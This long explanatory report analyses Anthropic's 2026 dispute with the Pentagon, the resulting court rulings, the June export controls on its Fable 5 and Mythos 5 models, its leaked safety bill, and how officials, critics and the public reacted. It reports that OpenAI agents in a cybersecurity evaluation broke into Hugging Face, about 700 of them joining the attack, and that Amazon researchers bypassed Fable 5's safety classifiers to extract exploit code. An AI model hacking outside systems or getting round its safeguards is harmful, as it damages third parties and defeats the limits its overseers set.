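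Michael's greatest fear was that Anthropic might withdraw its help in the middle of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, traces this fear to an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the episode to Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael concluded that the company might make its software stop working.

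Once it became clear that Anthropic could not access a model after delivery, the government argued instead that Anthropic, which trains each new version, could change the next one to reflect its own moral judgements without telling anyone, and that tests might not reveal the change. Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026) reports that at a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber", so keeping an old version wouldn't solve the problem.

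This second argument is much better than the first because it requires only that the supplier has strong views and that nobody can fully inspect its product. It doesn't depend on a secret switch or bad faith.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic presented its restrictions as a manufacturer's warning. In an email of January 15, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals were based on the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He thought, for example, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it, an objection that no test result would remove.

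The company denied wanting a veto. Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before February 27, he had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that its executive had questioned. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to gain control of military operations would have little reason to do.

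In California, the government barely answered Anthropic's technical evidence. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Unless there is a particular reason to distrust Anthropic, the government's argument about the next version therefore applies equally to any competitor that might replace it.

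Anthropic also pointed to officials' conduct. They had cleared the company for classified work while the same two restrictions were in force, and Lin found no recorded supply chain concern before March 2. Hegseth declared the company a danger to national security only days after threatening to compel its services as essential to national security. From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

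Some of this has an innocent explanation. The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, and depending on a supplier it distrusted was a good reason to start leaving. Michael's March 4 email is harder to explain that way, because he was trying to prolong a relationship he had called an unacceptable threat two days earlier.

Most of the government's arguments support buying from another company, since a department that wants unlimited use need not keep a supplier that won't allow it. The arguments are much weaker support for the claim that Anthropic endangered national security, and that claim created most of the financial risk to the company.

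### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported when it announced a funding round on February 12.

| What Anthropic lost or put at risk | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The Pentagon moved most of its work to other suppliers |
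| Business with defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | 50–100% of this revenue, by Anthropic's estimate | Contractors began to reassess, and many looked for a way out |
| Total 2026 revenue | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars", by Anthropic's estimate | A March court order blocked much of the threat |
| Other federal work | No separate estimate | Agencies cut off access; one partner dropped Claude for a Food and Drug Administration contract |
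| Confidence of business customers | Worried inquiries from more than 100 of them | Nobody has published a count of those that left |

Even a loss of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would have been 20 times the agreement's annual value. Anthropic's executives had an interest in a high figure because they were asking a judge for protection, and their estimate assumed that every measure would take full effect. The government offered no estimate but pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth during the spring and its rising valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her order of March 26 had already suspended the measures before her. That is a sound reason to discount the growth, but it also means that the largest losses in the table were still possible but had not occurred.

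The Pentagon said in June that it had already moved two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. It is unclear how much of the $200 million Anthropic had received by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, and three similar groups told the appeals court that the designation also imposed heavy compliance burdens on businesses with no part in the dispute. Some would have to re-engineer products that contained Claude to keep their military contracts. A contractor in that position has reason to avoid other suppliers that seem likely to quarrel with the government. An AI company that refuses the government's terms could therefore lose other customers too, though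 no one has measured this effect.

Outsiders can judge Anthropic's values better by the risk it accepted in February than by what it eventually lost. Amodei may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out his threat, or expected a judge to stop him. But unless Amodei was almost certain of one or the other, he was risking far more than the agreement.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic twice on March 3, under separate laws. Anthropic could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal court, but Congress had reserved challenges to the other for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

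| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision of the 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Relevant conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or other subversion | These and manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
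| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

In San Francisco, Lin decided the free speech claim in two steps. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. She found direct evidence in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and had announced the punishment before anyone had written the findings meant to justify it.

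The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Its own lawyers undermined this argument by maintaining that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract allowed. By that reasoning, even accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have protected the company. Lin also asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

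She ruled against the government on several other grounds. Officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted. Section 3252 concerns covert attacks by adversaries, not a supplier's open argument over contract terms. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters mentioned none. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for ordering contractors to boycott Anthropic.

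Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, declining on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The designation therefore remained in force while Lin's order blocked the parallel designation.

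In September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny quotes their central holding, that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their reading, a company manipulates a product if it shapes how the product works in order to deny the user some function, even if its intentions are noble. They accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic without studying every contractor's possible uses of Claude. They also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since seen the government's materials and replied, and on June 3 Hegseth had denied its request for reconsideration.

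The two courts disagreed about free speech partly because they considered different speech. Lin treated Anthropic's public explanation of its refusal as protected. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the company's support for tighter AI regulation, which it agreed was protected, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety without punishment support the majority's finding, but Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because Michael objected in writing to how the company had conducted itself in the press.

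The rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, but it read the 2018 law as giving the Secretary more power.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the majority's reading of "manipulate". The word appears in the 2018 law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she argued that it must also refer to deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her reading fits the surrounding words better. The majority's definition could cover almost any software supplier that limits what its product does, so companies would have to rely on the Secretary not to use the law against them.

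On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and justified this by citing urgency in a single sentence.
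- The Constitution also required advance notice, and the ruling leaves an American company with "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- The majority found no intent to retaliate, despite the Pentagon's own words about Anthropic's "ideology".

The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse forecast a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Section 4713 designation stands until the court acts.

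### The price of the next refusal

If Lin's ruling survives, the next AI company to refuse the Pentagon can expect to lose its Pentagon contracts but perhaps little else. Officials could still buy from a competitor, but they could not punish the company for its criticism by banning it across the government or having contractors boycott it. For Anthropic, losing only the Pentagon contracts would have meant losing at most $100 million a year, compared with several billion under the broader penalties.

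Protection of this kind comes late, however. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order and six months for a final ruling, and contractors had started to leave within days. It had enough money to wait and to pay its lawyers. A start-up that made half its sales through defence contractors might have to give in before a judge had read its complaint. Lin's reasoning also protects companies most when they refuse in public. A company that objects privately has no public speech for the government to retaliate against, so it would have to rely on her narrow reading of Section 3252 and on its right to notice.

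If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, companies whose products reach the Pentagon through other contractors could lose much more by refusing its terms. The Secretary could treat the rejection of a term he considers essential as evidence of a supply chain risk, and this could apply to any AI developer because they all shape their models through training. The refusing company would then lose both its own contract and its place in other contractors' work for the department. Its replacement would face the same threat. Henderson described that supplier's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

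Officials might seldom have to use this power, because a believable threat could be enough to get their way in negotiations. Companies with large defence businesses would probably concede earlier, and some with firm limits might stay out of the market. A company that still refused after such a threat would give outsiders stronger evidence of its commitment than Anthropic did, because it would have less reason to hope that a court would protect it.

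If both rulings stand, a careful Secretary would rely on the 2018 law, leave other agencies and unrelated commerce alone, and give the rejected contract term as his only reason. Anthropic won in San Francisco largely because Trump and Hegseth expressed their anger publicly and Michael put his in writing. Officials in a future dispute with another company may have learned not to leave such a record.

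## How elite judgements of AI companies changed during 2026

On February 27, Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. On September 29, he hosted Amodei and other technology executives at the White House to sign an agreement on AI safety. Three weeks later, AI safety advocates, who share many of Anthropic's stated worries, were attacking the company over a bill it had drafted.

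We have few cases from 2026 of the same person judging the same thing on two dates, so it is hard to know whether both groups changed their minds, although they appear to have.

### The defence of Anthropic in February and March

Anthropic's defenders agreed that the Pentagon had gone too far, but on little else. Altman had just signed his own deal with the Pentagon. He still told it, publicly and privately, that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, as CNN's Gold reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact*.

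On March 5, 30 former military and intelligence officials and technology policy leaders asked Congress to investigate what they called a "dangerous precedent". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called the designation "shortsighted, self-destructive, and a gift to our adversaries". Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not running for re-election, told Axios that the public fight was "sophomoric", a criticism of both sides' conduct more than a defence of Anthropic.

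Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers on their platforms for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the formal designation allowed this, despite what Hegseth had announced. All three companies had a commercial reason to welcome that conclusion.

Most of these people were judging the government's punishment, so a former official who signed the March letter could attack Anthropic's lobbying in October without being inconsistent.

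Emil Michael's messages allow one of the few direct comparisons between private and public statements. On March 5, a day after his "very close" email to Amodei, he announced on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. The Information had meanwhile published an internal memo in which Amodei blamed the dispute partly on Anthropic's failure to give Trump "dictator-style praise". Amodei apologised for its tone. The memo may have ended the talks, or Michael may have wanted to look tougher in public than he was in private, and his two messages are consistent with both explanations.

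### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

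Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, summarised media reports that Amazon had taken the finding to the White House. Some of those reports said Amazon had gone to Anthropic first.

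Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter came from that stake. It may have been alarmed by what its researchers saw. But it also develops and sells competing models, and analysts told Roytburg that it might not mind a setback for the leading company.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

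The administration's stated fear that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards was reasonable. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without them, and outsiders had bypassed them within three days. Officials could not know how much more the next bypass would unlock, and Anthropic had conceded at launch that probably no developer could make a model immune to such attacks.

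Anthropic disputed how much this bypass mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. Every model Anthropic later tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit code. This supported its position on the bypass, because removing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker if he could get the code from a weaker model.

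Dozens of security executives agreed in a June 14 protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They described the disputed capability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a signatory and co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the order also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find flaws in their own software. In his view, the normal remedy was to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

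On the same day, Hegseth wrote that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that each passing day proved it right. He instead presented the directive as vindication, although it concerned hacking and the February dispute had been over contract terms.

The government backed down in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days offline.

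By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

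Lutnick changed his position after both the technical repair and the promises, so it's hard to say which persuaded him. Anthropic's account of the government's testing suggests it was the promises. The company says government researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the repair can't have reduced the danger much.

The episode is weak evidence about Anthropic's principles. Bove cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but the company obeyed as soon as it received a legal order. None of the promises it made in June affected the two red lines.

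### Rivals and conservatives over the summer

In July, hundreds of companies signed an open letter in favour of permissive rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, and Anthropic declined.

In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an August 17 article in The American Conservative, Bokhari (2026) saw Anthropic's safety warnings as serving its business. Anthropic was lobbying for mandatory safety tests and for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers use one model to train another. Both measures could hold back open-weight competitors. Amodei replied to this kind of charge by denying that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models as a category.

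Bokhari objected to Anthropic's influence over who may build AI, whereas Thayer, at the America First Policy Institute, objected to its influence over how the military may use AI. Both conservatives portrayed the company as wanting to control decisions that belong to others, so a reader could easily mistake the two articles for one growing case against it. The rivals who signed the July letter had not reversed themselves. Altman's view that the Pentagon should not blacklist Anthropic is compatible with any view of open-weight models.

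### Amodei at the White House

Trump's treatment of Anthropic softened in September, just as the company's public warnings became more frightening. By September 10, several employees had written online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Their posts set off what Newport called a "tsunami of media attention" in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Amodei had become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced models.

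Amodei nevertheless signed the White House accord on September 29, alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the one-page pact as a formal embrace of industry self-regulation after a run of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

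Trump hadn't accepted the red lines, and his government had successfully defended the designation in the appeals court only four days earlier. He and Amodei could meet without either giving up a position because Trump now wanted something different from Anthropic. In February his officials had wanted a contract term that Amodei considered unacceptable, but in September Trump wanted the company to sign a safety pledge that Amodei considered too weak but harmless.

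### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, set out its main provisions:

- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check AI companies' models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
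- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
- The department could ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
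- No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- The bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

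The court procedure drew the angriest response. Judges would decide each question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't tell judges to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He also thought the bill would probably make such a model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

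Hashim acknowledged that parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act. The draft had good rules on AI companies' security and dealt with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic first defended the text. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published Cimino's reply at length: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, shows him making four points:

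- Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and the new wording would give the states a clearer role.
- Courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model is "substantial" and needs protection against abuse.
- The damage thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them.
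- The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language.

Amodei himself later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

The draft was consistent with what Anthropic had asked for in June, when it lost Fable 5 and said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court hearing fits that description. The draft is much harder to reconcile with the company's 2024 condition, because a law that overrides state rules, lets evaluators certify themselves and gives no agency the power to tighten the standards later is not a very strong federal standard.

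Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, but Cimino's concern about abuse makes it plausible. The June order gave the company a strong reason to make blocking difficult, while safety advocates wanted it to be easy. If Hashim is right, the administration's hostility led Anthropic to lose the advocates' goodwill.

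Mowshowitz and Anthropic drew opposite lessons from the June order. He wrote that the government had improvised badly, but that officials need to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. A court hearing takes time, and losing control of an advanced AI system might be impossible to reverse. Cimino had compared the procedure to those for workplace and chemical hazards, but Mowshowitz dismissed those hazards as ordinary dangers.

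### Soares and the November critics

On November 19, the day after Anthropic priced its shares, Nate Soares published an essay titled *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares, who posts as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superintelligent AI. He wrote that leaders of AI companies admit their technology might destroy humanity and excuse themselves by promising to build it more safely than competitors would.

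Soares did not reject this excuse outright, saying he wasn't confident what the right choice was in such dire circumstances. But he argued that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary, and he thought Amodei was neglecting that duty. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to what a recently resigned researcher really thought of Anthropic.

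Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in general terms in October, when he argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier. That answers only part of Soares's argument. Even if Anthropic is right to stay at the frontier, its chief executive could still tell a television audience plainly how great he thinks the danger is.

Soares had little support to withdraw, even though his essay looks like part of a loss of support. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI with current methods. Mowshowitz had also been critical well before the draft bill. His *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay Amodei published in January, complained that Amodei described a danger that might kill everyone and then ruled out any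 response that required much sacrifice. In October, he still praised the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) for taking bold stands that involved substantial sacrifice.

Bullock had applied a similar test to other people's proposals. In July, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode too many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*). His October criticism of Anthropic seems to come from the same habit of examining bills closely, regardless of who wrote them.

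Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, did change his mind. He joined in October 2024 believing that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks of AI built it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained that he had left about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He still believed that the company chose altruistic people and that Amodei cared immensely about the world, but he was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind. He wrote that Anthropic had first planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, but had gradually come to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

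Other critics that month had no earlier position to compare. The British commentator Matthew d'Ancona attacked the company's "pious claims" in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026). CA23, an anonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, was more careful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) listed six arguments for the company's approach, including that it had probably improved some competitors' safety practices, before concluding that the strategy was deeply flawed.

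### OpenAI after accepting the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI's standing collapsed even though it avoided Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

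Eight state attorneys general then sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

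Only California's suit makes a legal claim based on the break-in. The October suits concern what ChatGPT told its users, and Florida sued in June, before the break-in. None of these allegations concerns OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, so they are weak evidence that anyone who approved of the agreement came to regret it. They do show a limit to what OpenAI gained by signing, since goodwill at the Pentagon doesn't stop state attorneys general, who answer to different voters, from suing.

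The Hugging Face break-in also hurt Anthropic indirectly. Mowshowitz wrote that objections to the damage thresholds in California's law had always been valid, but that critics now had a real example to set against the industry's arguments. His view of the thresholds hadn't changed, but he had become more hopeful about what critics could win, so he was less willing to accept a compromise from Anthropic.

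### Changes of mind and changes of speaker

| Group | Early in the year | Later | What came just before | Did anyone change their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Trump bans Anthropic (February 27) | Controls on Fable 5 (June 12), lifted on June 30; accord with Amodei (September 29) | Amazon's finding; new safeguards and promises; a run of safety failures | Its conduct changed, but the designation stayed in force |
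| Pentagon | Hegseth calls Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in private (February 24) and accuses it of betrayal in public (February 27) | Hegseth says Anthropic is out "forever" (June 14) | Amodei's refusal; the export controls | No clear sign of it; his public hostility was steady |
| Congress | Gillibrand condemns the designation; Tillis criticises the public fight | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act (July) | The designation; the release of Mythos | Different members, different subject |
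| Rival executives | Altman opposes the designation | Rivals sign the open-weights letter (July) | The Pentagon's threats; a dispute over open-weight models | Different subject |
| Former officials and security executives | Former officials ask Congress to investigate (March 5) | Security executives protest against the export controls (June 14) | The designation; the June directive | Both groups criticised the government |
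| Conservative commentators | Trump calls Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" (February 27), setting the tone | Bokhari attacks its motives (August 17) | Anthropic's refusal to sign the July letter | Different complaint |
| Safety advocates | Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's January essay | Calvin, Bullock and others attack the draft bill (October); Soares and Zarkesh publish (November) | The leak; the share sale | Zarkesh did; Mowshowitz and Soares largely did not |

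Trump's insult comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026).

Zarkesh is the clearest case in the table, because he described both his old belief and his new one. Trump's change was more consequential but is weaker evidence of his opinion of Anthropic, since a president can work with a company he still distrusts. A monthly count of favourable and hostile statements would show a large swing in elite opinion, but most of it would come from new speakers and new subjects.

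### Four explanations

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people take their opinions largely from the political leaders they hear. People who follow politics closely hear the most, but they are also the best at rejecting messages from the other side. So when leaders disagree along party lines, the best-informed citizens divide most sharply.

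Zaller was explaining public opinion, but his account fits part of this record. Trump called Anthropic left-wing, his officials followed, and prominent Democrats objected. The account does not explain why Trump softened, since he was the one giving the cue. Senator Tillis is a partial exception, but he was about to retire and had less to fear from his party. OpenAI's troubles also crossed party lines, since they involved the attorneys general of Florida and California, who belong to different parties. A better test of Zaller's account would be whether conservative writers who attacked Anthropic in the summer softened their criticism after Trump's dinner with Amodei.

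Bullock described a remarkable shift in what Trump's officials said about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. They had spent months dismissing the national security risks, but Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws, which gave them a good reason to reconsider. This evidence is the best explanation for the administration's new interest in testing models before release.

Evidence that AI is dangerous explains less well how officials treated particular companies. Anthropic's tests suggested that several competitors' models could do what alarmed the government in June, yet the directive applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such evidence can also push an official in either direction, because it makes a cautious developer more useful as a partner but more worrying as a supplier that might refuse.

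**Commercial interest** explains the cloud companies' behaviour well. Microsoft, Google and Amazon defended their right to keep offering Claude and said little about surveillance or weapons. Commercial interest explains Amazon's conduct in June much less well, because it would fit almost anything Amazon did. Amazon reported the flaw, which we can explain as an attempt to hurt a competitor, but we could also have explained silence as protecting its investment. Commercial motives are also an unlikely reason for Calvin or Soares to criticise Anthropic, since neither works for a competitor.

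**Following the crowd.** In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called misstating one's views under social pressure "preference falsification". It can make opinion seem to change overnight. Suppose ten executives privately think the designation is wrong. Two would say so if one other person had, a third if two had, a fourth if three had, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for nine. At first nobody speaks. Then one of the first two gets angry enough to speak anyway. The other joins him, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have spoken, although nine of them have the same views and fears as the day before.

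The burst of support in early March could have happened this way, but people who had been waiting for the Pentagon's formal notice could also have reacted independently when it came on March 4. The reasons people give can help distinguish the two explanations, because people who are only following others tend to repeat their reasons. The October critics, who had evidently read the bill, mostly gave different ones. Bullock objected to the evaluators, Calvin to the instructions for judges, and Nat Purser of the evaluation group AVERI to the lack of any way to update the rules.

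Private records would be better evidence, but they seldom become public. Outsiders can compare what Hegseth and Michael said in private with what they said in public mainly because Anthropic sued. Nobody has similar records for the executives who stayed silent in March. Those executives may have agreed with the Pentagon, feared it, or been waiting for someone else to speak.

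## How customers, the public and staff reacted, and for how long

Most people with a view of Anthropic's refusal never stated it in public, but pollsters recorded some of their opinions, and data companies estimated how many people installed Claude or deleted ChatGPT. In March, voters who heard a short account of both positions preferred Anthropic's to Hegseth's by about three to two, and the number of Americans using Claude's app each day nearly tripled. It is harder to establish how long either reaction lasted, because nobody seems to have repeated the poll, and the new products Anthropic released in the following months could also have affected app use.

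### Polls taken during the dispute

Morning Consult ran two of the polls. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) presented the firm's online survey of 1,976 adults on February 25, the day before Amodei refused. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that usually favours the technology industry. On March 6–8, Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) announced those results for the group, whose president had just signed the former officials' letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

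Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reported an online survey of 1,251 likely voters that Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, ran over the same three days. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reported an online survey of 1,541 registered voters that the firm ran on March 8–12.

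Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had the strongest method of the five. Interviewers called random phone numbers and spoke to 1,397 adults on March 19–23, and no campaign group commissioned the poll. The interviewers asked about military uses of AI in general but not about Anthropic.

| What the pollster asked about | For the limit | Against it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
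| Meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force | 75% | — | Rocco |
| Companies' responsibility to limit how others use their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | — | ITIF |
| Whether the government may force unrestricted access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data | 66% | — | Demand Progress |
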